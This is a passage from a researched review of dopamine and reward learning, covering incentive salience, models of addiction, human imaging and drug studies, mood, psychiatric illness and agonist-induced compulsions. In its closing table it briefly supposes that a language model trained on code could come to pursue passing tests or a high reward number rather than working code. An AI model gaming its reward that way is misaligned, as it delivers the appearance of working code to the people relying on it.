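Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested that conclusion in 1991 in rats that ate when stimulated through electrodes in the brain. The stimulation did not increase the rats' positive reactions to sweetness and, if anything, increased signs of disgust. But an electrode activates every kind of nerve fibre near its tip, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of dopamine. The mice that kept pressing for light-driven activation of their dopamine neurons, even when it came with a foot shock, are more specific evidence that dopamine can sustain pursuit despite punishment.

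Evidence from people is ambiguous. In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Robert Heath let a patient stimulate his own brain by pressing a button. The man pressed it more than a thousand times in a session and protested when Heath disconnected it. Heath reported that the man felt pleasure, alertness and sexual arousal, but Berridge has argued that the urge to press exceeded any pleasure the man described.

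### A disgusting taste becomes attractive

A TD learner gives a cue the value of the outcomes that have followed it. In incentive salience theory, Berridge argues that how strongly a cue attracts an animal also depends on the state of the animal's body and brain when it encounters the cue again, so the attraction can change before the animal learns anything new.

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested 12 rats with three metal levers. One lever came out of the wall just before a device put water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. Another came out before sugar water, and the third predicted nothing. The rats nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

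After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Five days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever had lost most of its attraction.

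The experiment separates "wanting" from past learning but not from "liking", because more than 80 per cent of the rats also showed positive facial reactions to the salt lever before they had tasted salt in the new state.

The experiment also did not establish the role of dopamine. In other rats, the researchers stained the brain for Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity. Fos in the VTA and accumbens rose most when the rats saw the salt lever while short of salt, but the stain did not show whether the active neurons were dopamine neurons. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens did not reduce rats' appetite for salt, though it affected how much water they drank.

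### Can learned values explain the salt result?

A TD learner with a single value for each cue cannot explain it. If the salt lever is worth −1, it stays at −1 until the rat tastes salt in the new state. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* therefore adds the animal's current state as a factor κ:

incentive salience = r + log κ + γV(next state)

Here r is the learned value. κ is 1 in the state the animal was in when it learned, so log κ is 0. If salt deficiency raises κ to 20, log κ is about 3, and the value of the salt lever rises from −1 to +2 (ignoring the last term). But if κ applied to every cue, the value of the lever that predicted nothing would also rise, from 0 to 3, yet the rats continued to ignore that lever. The factor must apply only to cues for salt, so the brain must know which outcome each lever predicts.

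Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, give the learner that knowledge by storing a separate value for each type of reward, such as salt, sugar or water. Each value learns from its own TD error, and the animal's current needs m determine how the values combine:

V(cue) = m₁V₁(cue) + m₂V₂(cue) + …

The salt lever predicts one unit of salt, so its salt value is 1. When the body has enough salt, m for salt might be −1, which makes the lever's total value −1. When the body lacks salt, m becomes +1 and the total value rises to +1. The sugar lever and the neutral lever have no salt value, so their total values do not change.

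A learned-value model can therefore explain the result if the brain already treats salt as a separate kind of reward. The model also predicts that dopamine neurons differ in which rewards they respond to. Millidge and colleagues found signs of this in 19 neurons from one monkey, some of which responded more to cues for banana and others to cues for juice. This sample is too small to settle the question.

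Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, explain the salt result as a form of model-based evaluation. The rat knows that the lever leads to a salty taste, and its brain works out what that taste is worth in its current state. Ordinary planning would not be enough, because all the rat's memories of that taste were bad.

Rats do not always revalue outcomes so quickly. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty rather than hungry, they did not favour the lever unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. The LessWrong essay *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* suggests that timing explains the difference. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem may respond to predictions of specific bodily events,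 such as salt in the mouth, but only when the event is imminent. In the salt experiment, the salt arrived as the lever withdrew, whereas a rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk to the dish. In one of Balleine's experiments, a change in hunger immediately altered how often rats opened the flap in front of the food, but not how often they pressed the lever. This fits the suggestion, although the smell of food at the flap could also have influenced them.

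### Approaching the cue or the food

When a lever comes out of the wall for a few seconds before a food pellet drops into a dish, some rats, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and gnaw it. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the dish. Neither response affects whether the food comes.

In 2011 Shelly Flagel and colleagues compared dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of sign-trackers and goal-trackers. In sign-trackers, the dopamine response moved from the food to the lever during training, as a prediction error should. In goal-trackers, the response to the food persisted, although these rats had learned equally well that the lever predicted it. Blocking dopamine receptors prevented rats from learning to sign-track but not from learning to goal-track. A 2026 review, *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, argues that if dopamine simply carried a prediction error, it should have shown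 the same pattern in both groups.

Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues (2014) defend the prediction-error account of dopamine in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*. In their model, each rat combines a model-based system with a model-free one that assigns separate values to the lever and the dish. Sign-trackers rely more on the model-free system. The dish stays in the cage between trials, so goal-trackers keep visiting it and finding nothing. This lowers the dish's value, so the next pellet is again a surprise. A reward prediction error can therefore produce both dopamine patterns.

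Sign-tracking and goal-tracking may also differ less in their dependence on dopamine than Flagel's group found. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* reports that rats needed D1 receptors to learn either response, but D2 receptors only for sign-tracking. The study compared cues rather than types of rat, using a lever to evoke sign-tracking and a click to evoke goal-tracking.

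Experiments with uncertain rewards give a clearer reason to doubt that a cue's attraction depends only on its predicted value. A TD model assigns a lower value to a lever that brings food half the time than to one that always does. But Terry Robinson and Berridge report that rats approach and gnaw the uncertain lever more.

Researchers disagree about whether sign-tracking changes when the food loses its value. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* found that it does not, but *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that a later study contests this. In the salt experiment, the lever's attractiveness changed immediately and equally in rats that had earlier been sign-trackers and goal-trackers. Making a disgusting outcome attractive may differ from making a good one less attractive.

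Some children also approach and touch an object that signals a reward, and reward cues can capture adults' attention against their will. People more prone to this behaviour also tend to be more impulsive. Lowering dopamine reduces how strongly alcohol cues capture attention, which suggests a shared mechanism. However, looking at a cue is much weaker evidence of "wanting" than gnawing it, as some animals do.

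### Acting for reward and holding back to avoid loss

Reward cues can also distort choices by making people more likely to act. Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, asked people to learn whether to press a button or hold back after seeing each of four patterns. Correct responses to two patterns won money, and correct responses to the other two avoided losing it. People had trouble holding back to win money and acting to avoid a loss. This is Pavlovian bias, a tendency to act when a cue predicts reward and to hold back when it predicts punishment, whatever the task requires.

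A learner that stores only the value Q of each action would master all four patterns equally well. The researchers added two terms to the strength of the tendency to act:

W(go) = Q(go) + b + πV(pattern)

W(no-go) = Q(no-go)

Here b is a general tendency to act, V is the value of the pattern, and π sets how much that value affects action. Suppose b is 0.2, π is 0.8, and V is 0.5 for patterns that can lead to winning money and −0.5 for patterns that can lead to losing it. Suppose also that a person has learned to value the correct response 0.6 more than the wrong one.

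| Correct response | Lead of the correct response in Q | Lead after adding the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Act to win | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Hold back to win | 0.6 | 0 |
| Act to avoid losing | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Hold back to avoid losing | 0.6 | 0.8 |

This person knows that holding back wins more money but is equally likely to press. The two pathways through the striatum may explain this, because dopamine released by a reward cue favours the D1 neurons that promote action. But the behaviour does not show that dopamine is responsible.

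*Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence* (Huys, Cools and colleagues, 2011) found that the bias also depends on the kind of action. Reward cues encouraged approach and discouraged withdrawal, and punishment cues did the opposite, so reward cues do not simply make people more active. *Interindividual differences in Pavlovian influence on learning are consistent* (2023) found that the strength of the bias is a fairly stable trait.

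### Addiction as excessive "wanting"

People addicted to drugs often relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and many people become addicted to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal symptoms. This is hard to explain if, as researchers thought for much of the twentieth century, people become addicted because they take drugs first for pleasure and later to escape withdrawal.

In 1993 Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed incentive sensitisation, in which repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people react more strongly to drugs and their cues. Because dopamine produces "wanting", the cues become more compelling even if the drug is no more pleasant than before. The change lasts for months or years, so a place or piece of equipment associated with the drug can trigger relapse long after the person has stopped using it.

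A ten-year study of drinkers supports separating wanting from liking. Those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. However, these reports measured conscious desire, which the theory distinguishes from "wanting". Animals can even pursue something unpleasant. Rats that received amygdala stimulation when they touched an electrified rod climbed over a barrier to touch it again, despite the shocks.

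### Addiction as an error that never cancels

David Redish proposed a different explanation in 2004. Ordinary rewards stop producing errors once the learner predicts them, but addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, regardless of what the learner expects. If D is the dopamine that the drug itself adds, the error becomes:

δ = the larger of r + γV(next state) − V(state) + D, and D

The error can never fall below D, so the value of taking the drug keeps growing. Suppose the drug is worth 1, D is 0.2, the learning rate is 0.1, and nothing follows the drug. Once the stored value reaches 1, an ordinary reward of the same size would no longer change it. The drug still adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 each time, so after another hundred uses the stored value is 3.

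If a drug always produces a positive error, as Redish proposed, an animal should learn about a new cue even when an old one already predicts the drug. But in 2007 Leigh Panlilio and colleagues found that an old cue for cocaine blocked learning about a new one. That year another group found that most rats chose sweetened water over cocaine, which is surprising if the drug's value grows without limit.

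Results from stimulating dopamine neurons with light fit the theory better than results from cocaine. In experiments by Usypchuk and colleagues, the stimulation still caused rats to learn about a new cue, even after they had ample opportunity to learn to expect the stimulation. Cocaine has other effects that an animal can learn to predict, which may be why it does not act like dopamine stimulation alone.

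Both theories explain why someone might pursue a drug more without enjoying it more. They differ on what happens when the person stops taking it. In Redish's model, the drug's value cannot grow without further drug use. But craving is often stronger after a month of abstinence than in the first few days, a pattern called incubation. Terry Robinson and Berridge suggest that short-lived tolerance hides sensitisation at first and then fades. Incubation favours their theory, although a learned value could also seem to grow if withdrawal initially suppressed its effect on behaviour.

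Some brain scans show that people with addictions release less dopamine in response to drugs, not more, which is a difficulty for the sensitisation theory. Terry Robinson and Berridge reply that sensitised responses often appear only in settings the person associates with the drug, so laboratory scans can miss them. In one study, cocaine users who prepared the drug with their usual equipment had heightened dopamine responses, whereas studies without that equipment found weaker ones. A direct test would scan the same people with and without the equipment. Separate evidence for sensitisation comes from Parkinson's patients, some of whom develop compulsive urges on drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors.

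Opioids are the most disputed case. Critics argue that people can become addicted to them without the dopamine systems that produce "wanting", and the mice without dopamine that still preferred a place linked to morphine seem to support this. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that incentive-sensitization theory does apply to opioids. Cues for heroin and fentanyl activate dopamine neurons in rats, and heroin cues evoke unusually strong responses in reward-related brain regions in people who use the drug. The mice's place preference shows that morphine is rewarding without dopamine, but not whether an opioid cue could become compelling without it.

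## Reward prediction errors in people: imaging, drugs, mood and illness

Most studies of reward prediction errors in people measure blood oxygen, as do the scans that show strong responses to heroin cues. To connect these measurements with dopamine, researchers give people drugs that alter dopamine and, in a few surgical patients, measure it with electrodes.

### Errors in brain scans

To look for prediction errors with functional MRI, researchers fit a learning model to a person's choices and use it to calculate an error for every trial. They smooth these errors to match the slow rise and fall of blood oxygen, and look for brain regions whose activity follows the smoothed signal. In 2003 two groups, led by Samuel McClure and John O'Doherty, found such activity in the striatum of people learning when to expect a sweet drink.

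Activity in a region that responds only to winning would also correlate fairly well with the prediction error, because wins tend to produce positive errors. In 2010 Robb Rutledge and colleagues used a stricter test on brain activity in people playing lotteries. A signal that carries the error must be larger for a better prize from the same lottery, smaller for the same prize from a better lottery, and equal for all prizes that were certain in advance. Activity in the nucleus accumbens met these conditions, but activity in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex that responds to many striking events, did not.

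Corlett, Mollick and Kober (2022), in *Meta-analysis of human prediction error for incentives, perception, cognition, and action*, pooled 464 comparisons from 263 papers, covering 6,454 healthy adults. They marked every point within 10 millimetres of each reported peak, gave larger studies more weight, and compared the overlap with 5,000 random arrangements. Prediction errors about reward and punishment both engaged the midbrain, striatum and insula. The striatum and insula also responded when a perception or belief turned out to be wrong with no reward at stake. This fits Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman's proposal of a generalised prediction error, although overlap at this spatial scale cannot show that the same neurons respond in each case.

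Many of the pooled studies had searched only the striatum and midbrain, where animal research suggested they would find prediction errors. Studies that analysed the whole brain also found them in the prefrontal, parietal and visual cortex.

The midbrain is hard to scan because the VTA is small and close to pulsing blood vessels. *Stimulus-Dependent Adjustment of Reward Prediction Error in the Midbrain* (2011) nevertheless reports that midbrain activity tracked prediction errors about juice more closely than activity anywhere else did. This held at all eight learning rates tested, from 0.001 to 0.4, so a good fit of this kind is weak evidence for any particular learning rule.

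Drug studies link these signals more firmly to dopamine. Diederen, Ziauddeen and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum*, asked people to predict rewards that varied a little or a lot. An error of 10 points is a big surprise if rewards usually vary by 5 points and a small one if they vary by 20. In people who took a placebo, the midbrain and ventral striatum scaled their responses to this variability. Sulpiride, which blocks D2 receptors, weakened the scaling and made predictions less accurate.

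### Errors at the scalp

Electroencephalography (EEG) tracks brain activity within milliseconds through electrodes on the scalp, so researchers can use it to test whether the human error signal moves from the reward to the cue. About a quarter of a second after good news, the voltage over the front of the head becomes more positive. This response, called the reward positivity, probably comes from the anterior midcingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe.

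Gao, Wilson and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 73 adults who chose between two symbols on each of 240 trials, in *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues*. The better symbol was correct on 80 per cent of trials in one pair and 70 per cent in the other. In the first half, the voltage was 1.5 microvolts more positive after "correct" than after "incorrect". In the second half, this difference shrank to 0.6 microvolts and was no longer significant, while the response to the symbols became 1.2 microvolts more positive.

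TD learning predicts this shift. But both pairs of symbols led to reward, so the response to them may have grown with practice rather than with predicted value. The fastest learners showed no significant difference between the two kinds of feedback even in the first half. Gao and colleagues suggest that the signal had already moved to the cue during the first block of 60 trials, but they did not test this directly. They also cite evidence that an unexpected physical punishment evokes a reward positivity, which would fit a salience signal better than a reward prediction error.

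### Dopamine measured in patients

The blood-oxygen signal measured by fMRI mostly reflects a region's inputs, not its dopamine. Surgeons can measure dopamine directly when they implant electrodes for deep brain stimulation. With the patient's consent, they lower a carbon fibre into the brain and use voltammetry while the patient is awake and playing a game.

Kishida and colleagues measured dopamine in the striatum of 17 people with Parkinson's disease (*Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals*, 2016). The patients repeatedly bet part of their money on a market, then saw the price rise or fall. Their dopamine signal combined the reward prediction error with a counterfactual error, which is how much better or worse the outcome could have been.

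Suppose someone with $100 bets $10 and the price rises by 20 per cent. They gain $2 but would have gained $20 by betting everything. The missed $18 counts against the win, so dopamine can fall after a small winning bet. If the price drops by 20 per cent instead, they lose $2 but avoid losing $20, and dopamine can rise. After a large bet, the result is close to what betting everything would have produced, so dopamine looks more like an ordinary reward prediction error.

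Parkinson's disease had already destroyed many of these patients' dopamine neurons, so the illness might have caused the mixture. *An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring* proposes instead that the counterfactual part comes from a second system, which predicts unpleasant events and nearly mirrors the reward system.

Sands, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Sub-second fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors*, tested the idea of two systems in three patients with essential tremor, a disorder that probably spares dopamine. The patients learned which symbols tended to win or lose them a dollar. Across all trials, dopamine responses in the caudate, part of the dorsal striatum, did not differ between the positive and negative errors of an ordinary TD model. They did differ on trials with possible gains, 200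 to 300 milliseconds after the event, but not on trials with possible losses.

The researchers then fitted a model that learns about reward and punishment separately. In its simplest form:

P ← P + α(reward − P)

N ← N + α(punishment − N)

A symbol that wins or loses a dollar with equal probability has a value of 0 in an ordinary model, but in this model P and N are both 0.5. When the researchers sorted the trials by this model's errors, dopamine also varied with errors about punishment, and was lower 400 to 600 milliseconds after a worse-than-expected loss than after a better-than-expected one. The model also fitted the choices of 42 healthy adults better than the ordinary one. The dopamine evidence is weaker, because the statistics treat more than a thousand events from three people as independent observations.

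*Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context* (Batten and colleagues, 2024) measured both chemicals in four more Parkinson's patients as they accepted or rejected offers to split a sum of money. Dopamine followed the change in value from one offer to the next, much as a prediction error would, and serotonin followed the value of the current offer. Dopamine was also higher overall when the offers came from people than from a computer.

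The firing of human neurons fits the standard account more simply. In 2009 Kareem Zaghloul and colleagues recorded presumed dopamine neurons in Parkinson's patients and found that the neurons fired more after unexpected wins than after unexpected losses. Studies with more patients, and from other laboratories, are needed to show whether dopamine release in the human striatum follows the same pattern. All three release studies share an author, Read Montague, who helped propose the prediction-error hypothesis in 1997.

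### Levodopa, haloperidol and a failed replication

Researchers can study dopamine in healthy volunteers by giving them drugs that alter its signalling. In 2006 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues gave one group levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and another haloperidol, which blocks D2 receptors. The 13 people in each group chose between symbols that won money on either 80 or 20 per cent of trials, and between others that lost money.

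The levodopa group chose the symbol more likely to win more often than the haloperidol group did, and the difference between their striatal responses to positive and negative errors was larger. The groups did not differ in avoiding losses. A learning model that used the size of the striatal response as the effective size of the reward reproduced the difference in choices. These results linked dopamine to the error signal and the error signal to learning, but *L-DOPA and oxytocin influence the neural correlates of performance monitoring* points out that levodopa strengthened the striatal signal only in comparison with haloperidol, not with placebo.

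Chakroun, Wiehler and colleagues (2023), in *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males*, set out to replicate the gains part of the experiment. Thirty-one men each took placebo, levodopa and haloperidol on different days. They chose the better symbol on 87 per cent of trials with placebo and on 84 per cent with either drug. The researchers found little evidence that the drugs changed learning or the neural error signal.

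This does not refute the original finding, because the doses were higher and the task had no losses. People who are already right 87 per cent of the time also have little room to improve. Other results also conflict. *L-DOPA and oxytocin influence the neural correlates of performance monitoring* reports that levodopa weakened error signals in the ventral striatum of young men. It notes that an earlier study found stronger signals in older adults, whose dopamine systems may already work less well. Levodopa may also raise the background level of dopamine, which could make each burst stand out less.

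Haloperidol's effects are also hard to interpret, because a low dose can raise dopamine. Chakroun and colleagues found a sign of this in how quickly the men decided. In their model, evidence for each option builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold, and a lower threshold gives faster but less careful choices. Both drugs lowered the threshold, though the evidence was stronger for haloperidol. If both raise dopamine, comparing them does not show how high dopamine differs from low dopamine.

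Levodopa may affect some prediction errors more than others. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Aquili and Lim, 2025) describes an experiment in which people estimated their chances of various misfortunes and then learned the true rates. On levodopa, they adjusted their estimates less after bad news. Medicated Parkinson's patients also learn less from bad outcomes.

### Working memory that looks like reward learning

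A volunteer in a task like Pessiglione's could learn slowly from prediction errors or remember which symbol was right last time. Working memory can store the right symbol after one correct answer, but it fades quickly and holds only a few items. A drug that improves working memory could therefore seem to speed up reward learning.

Researchers can separate the two by changing how many items people have to learn at once. In a common model, the chance of choosing a response a is:

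P(a) = w × P_memory(a) + (1 − w) × P_learning(a)

w = ρ × the smaller of 1 and K/n

Here n is the number of items, K is how many fit in working memory, and ρ is how much the person relies on it. If K is 3 and ρ is 0.9, working memory determines 90 per cent of the choice with two items but 54 per cent with five.

Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, used such a task with 100 people. Participants saw sets of two to five pictures and learned which of three buttons went with each picture. PET scans measured how fast each person's striatum made dopamine. In separate sessions, participants took a placebo, sulpiride, or methylphenidate, which raises dopamine.

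People who made dopamine faster were more accurate, and in the fitted model this was because they relied more on working memory. Sulpiride made people less accurate and less reliant on working memory. With methylphenidate, accuracy rose more with each correct answer, which suggests faster reinforcement learning. In the model, methylphenidate raised the learning rate only in people who made dopamine quickly, and this effect was not significant after correction for the number of parameters tested.

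Dopamine therefore seems to help both kinds of learning, but experiments that do not vary the number of items cannot show which one a drug has changed. These include much of the work on levodopa and on patients, whose illnesses often impair working memory.

### Happiness after a gamble

Prediction errors may also affect how people feel. In 2014 Rutledge and colleagues had 26 people choose repeatedly between a certain sum and a gamble, and asked every few trials how happy they were. They fitted the ratings with this equation:

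happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

The sums run over all trials j up to the present trial t. CR is the certain reward, if the person chose it. EV is the average payoff of the gamble, if the person chose that, and RPE is what the gamble paid minus that average. The weights w set how much each term matters. Here γ is a forgetting factor, so older trials count for less.

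Suppose γ is 0.5, the baseline w₀ is 50, and the other weights are 1, 0.8 and 1.2.

| Trial | CR | EV | RPE | Total earned | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a certain 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 53 |
| Wins 10 on an even gamble for 10 or 0 | 0 | 5 | +5 | 13 | 61.5 |
| Loses the same gamble | 0 | 5 | −5 | 13 | 53.75 |

After the third trial, the person has more than four times as much money as after the first but is about as happy. Looking forward to a gamble raises happiness, but a high expectation also makes any given result less pleasing, and this second effect is larger because w₃ is larger than w₂. A win of 10 adds 10 points of happiness if the person expected 5, but only 8.8 if they expected 8.

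The equation also described the ratings of 18,420 people who played a similar game on their phones. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the quantities in the equation. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* reports that a drug that raises dopamine amplified the effect of prediction errors on happiness. Feeling happy about a result differs from liking what one receives, so this does not mean that dopamine makes a taste more pleasant.

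Mood also depends on prediction errors outside the laboratory. In 2020 William Villano and colleagues found that students' feelings after an exam depended more on how far the grade differed from their prediction than on the grade itself. In a later study, Bastien Blain and Rutledge varied the size and probability of rewards independently. They found that happiness depended on errors about probability, which players needed for learning, but not on errors about size. In another, Hanna Keren and colleagues found that early events in a session affected mood more than recent ones, the opposite of what a model with a forgetting factor predicts.

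### Mood as a running average

Eran Eldar and Yael Niv give mood a job in learning. In their account, mood is a running average of recent prediction errors:

h ← h + η(δ − h)

h rises after a series of pleasant surprises and falls after a series of disappointments. This average is useful when many rewards change together. For example, if several trees in an orchard bear more fruit than expected because spring has come, an animal in a good mood could raise its expectations of every tree without visiting them all.

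Mood then changes how rewards seem. If m is h squeezed into the range from −1 to 1, and f is a personal bias, then:

perceived reward = r × fᵐ

When f is 1, mood has no effect. When f is 1.5 and mood, m, is 0.5, a reward of 1 seems like 1.22. The person learns to expect 1.22, so when the good mood fades, a reward of 1 produces an error of −0.22. The disappointment lowers mood, which makes rewards seem smaller, and expectations fall until ordinary rewards surprise the person again. A strong bias can produce mood swings even when nothing in the world has changed.

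In 2015, Eldar and Niv tested whether mood biases perceived reward by letting people win or lose a large sum on a wheel of fortune between rounds with slot machines. People who scored high on a questionnaire about mood instability later preferred machines they had played after the win to equally good ones they had played after the loss, which supports such a bias. The idea that feedback between mood and perceived reward also drives the much longer cycles of bipolar disorder is a hypothesis.

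### Schizophrenia and aberrant salience

In 2003 Shitij Kapur proposed that psychosis begins when dopamine signals occur at the wrong moments and make irrelevant things seem important. In his account, the person feels that a stranger's glance or a number plate matters, and a delusion is their attempt to explain why. Kapur based the theory on incentive salience, but it can also be put in terms of prediction errors. If a stray dopamine burst adds 0.3 to the error just as a neutral event occurs, and the learning rate is 0.5, the event gains 0.15 in value even though it doesn't predict reward.

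PET scans have shown repeatedly that, on average, people with schizophrenia make and release more dopamine in the striatum than people without it. Nearly all antipsychotic drugs block D2 receptors. But the excess is greater in the dorsal striatum, whereas a theory based on reward cues predicts that it would be greater in the ventral striatum. PET is also too slow to show whether dopamine bursts come at the wrong time.

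Functional MRI studies partly support the theory. In 2008 Graham Murray and colleagues compared 13 people in an early psychotic episode with 12 healthy volunteers. The patients' midbrain and striatum responded less to reward prediction errors and more to neutral events, as the theory predicts. Other studies have found weak error signals in the striatum without the excessive response to neutral events. Antipsychotic drugs could themselves weaken the signals, although researchers have also found weak signals in patients not taking them.

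The behavioural evidence is no clearer. In 2009 Jonathan Roiser and colleagues had people respond to pictures in which some features predicted money and others did not. Patients as a group gave the irrelevant features no more weight than healthy people did, but patients with delusions gave them more weight than patients without delusions.

Lack of motivation in schizophrenia may have a different origin. *Reinforcement Learning and Dopamine in Schizophrenia*, a 2013 review, describes studies of patients doing tasks much like Pessiglione's. In one task, James Gold and colleagues found that patients with severe motivational symptoms learned to avoid losses but not to seek gains. An actor-critic model described their choices best. In that model, escaping an expected loss and winning an unexpected prize both produce a positive error, so the actor strengthens both actions without recording that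 only one yields a gain. Healthy people also seemed to use each action's expected payoff, an ability that probably depends on the orbitofrontal cortex. These patients could thus have a normal dopamine error but lack the stored values that should guide choice.

### Depression

Many people with depression lose interest in rewards. Their brains might compute prediction errors abnormally or fail to use normal ones. Some imaging studies have found weaker error signals in the striatum and midbrain of depressed people during learning. But in 2017 Rutledge and colleagues used gambles with the odds shown, so there was nothing to learn, and found that activity in the ventral striatum tracked prediction errors as well in people with moderate depression as in healthy people. In a separate sample of 1,833 smartphone users, prediction errors affected happiness just as much in people with more depressive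 symptoms, though their baseline happiness was lower.

The two sets of results fit together if depression alters what people learn to expect and leaves intact the comparison of outcome with expectation. Choices can help to locate the change. In the rule below, s is sensitivity to reward and α is the learning rate:

V ← V + α(s × r − V)

If two symbols pay 1 on 80 and 20 per cent of trials, their learned values normally settle around 0.8 and 0.2. Halving the learning rate α only delays this, whereas halving reward sensitivity s makes them settle at 0.4 and 0.1. With β at 3, a person with normal values picks the better symbol 86 per cent of the time and one with halved sensitivity 71 per cent, however long they practise. In 2013 Quentin Huys and colleagues reanalysed 392 sessions of a reward task and found that depression and loss of pleasure mostly reduced sensitivity, not the learning rate.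 However, halving s has the same effect on choices as halving β, so the data could also mean that depressed people choose less consistently.

A trial has since strengthened the case for treating depression with dopamine drugs. In 2025 Michael Browning and colleagues reported on 150 people in Britain whose depression had not responded to earlier antidepressants. Half added pramipexole, which stimulates D2 and D3 receptors, to their usual medication, and half added a placebo. After 12 weeks, scores on a 27-point symptom scale had fallen by 6.4 points with pramipexole and 2.4 with placebo. About 20 per cent of the pramipexole group stopped because of side effects such as nausea and disturbed sleep, compared with 5 per cent of the placebo group. Some patients may also have guessed from side effects which treatment they had.

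The trial shows that stimulating dopamine receptors can relieve depression, but not that it does so by correcting an error signal. Pramipexole acts steadily for hours, so it cannot supply well-timed bursts. In healthy volunteers, about two weeks of the drug improved learning from reward, and in the best model this was because stored values faded more slowly. If that also happens in depression, the drug helps people retain what they have learned from prediction errors.

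### Compulsive behaviour on dopamine agonists

Pramipexole, a dopamine agonist, was first used to treat Parkinson's disease. Some patients who take dopamine agonists begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, often with no history of doing so. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients with Parkinson's in the United States and Canada, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found at least one of these compulsive behaviours in 13.6 per cent. The rate was 17.1 per cent among patients taking an agonist and 6.9 per cent among the others.

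| Behaviour | Share of all patients |
|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 5.7% |
| Problem gambling | 5.0% |
| Binge eating | 4.3% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 3.5% |

The risk was higher in patients who were younger or unmarried, smoked, took levodopa as well, or had a family history of gambling problems. These figures are for a single point in time, but Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed 411 French patients and estimated in 2018 that 46 per cent developed such a disorder within five years. The estimate was about 52 per cent for those who had ever taken an agonist and 12 per cent for those who had not. The risk rose with dose and duration, and the behaviour gradually stopped after patients came off the drug. Newly diagnosed patients who have not started treatment have these problems no more often than healthy people, so the disease alone does not explain the problems.

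Why the drugs do this is less certain. *Trait Impulsivity as a Feature of Parkinson's Disease Treatment and Progression* (2024) describes an overdose as one possible explanation. The disease damages the SNc first and spares much of the VTA, so a dose that restores the dorsal striatum may overstimulate the reward regions below it. An agonist may also fill in the dips in dopamine that normally follow losses, so that a gambler learns little from losing but still learns from winning.

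In 2010 Valerie Voon and colleagues scanned patients with and without compulsive gambling or shopping. Dopamine agonists made the compulsive patients learn faster from gains and strengthened the error signal in their striatum, but did not have these effects in the other patients. Because the compulsive patients had already developed the problem, it is unclear from this experiment whether their response to the drug made them vulnerable to it or resulted from it.

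## How reward signals shape what a learner wants

Some Parkinson's patients became compulsive gamblers while taking dopamine agonists. The drugs changed a signal in their brains, but most of them pursued gambling, not the signal or the pill. The word "reward" can refer to three things, which can differ in cases like this: the outcome, such as a win or a drink of water; the signal that follows the outcome and changes the learner; or the goal the learner acts to bring about. Psychologists usually mean the outcome, and computer scientists usually mean the signal.

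| Role | Thirsty mouse at a lever | Language model learning to write code |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Water | The program passes its tests |
| Signal | Burst of dopamine | A number that sets how training adjusts the model |
| Goal | Water, the burst, or nothing | Working code, passed tests, a high number, or nothing |

### Where the brain's reward signal comes from

The TD equation takes the reward r as given. In a computer program, the designer writes the rule that produces r. *On the origin of the reward function*, a 2025 review, describes the common assumption that in animals, evolution has made some outcomes good or bad from the start, such as meat for a carnivore or a limb too close to a fire. How good an outcome is can also depend on the state of the body.

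Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a formula. The body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar near set points. Drive, D, measures how far the body has strayed from them, and reward is the fall in drive that an outcome brings:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose hunger is the only need, D is the square of the shortfall in food, and reward is the drop in D. A meal of 2 units that cuts the shortfall from 6 to 4 gives a reward of 36 − 16 = 20. If the shortfall was only 2, the same meal gives a reward of 4. With no shortfall, it gives −4, because it pushes the body past its set point.

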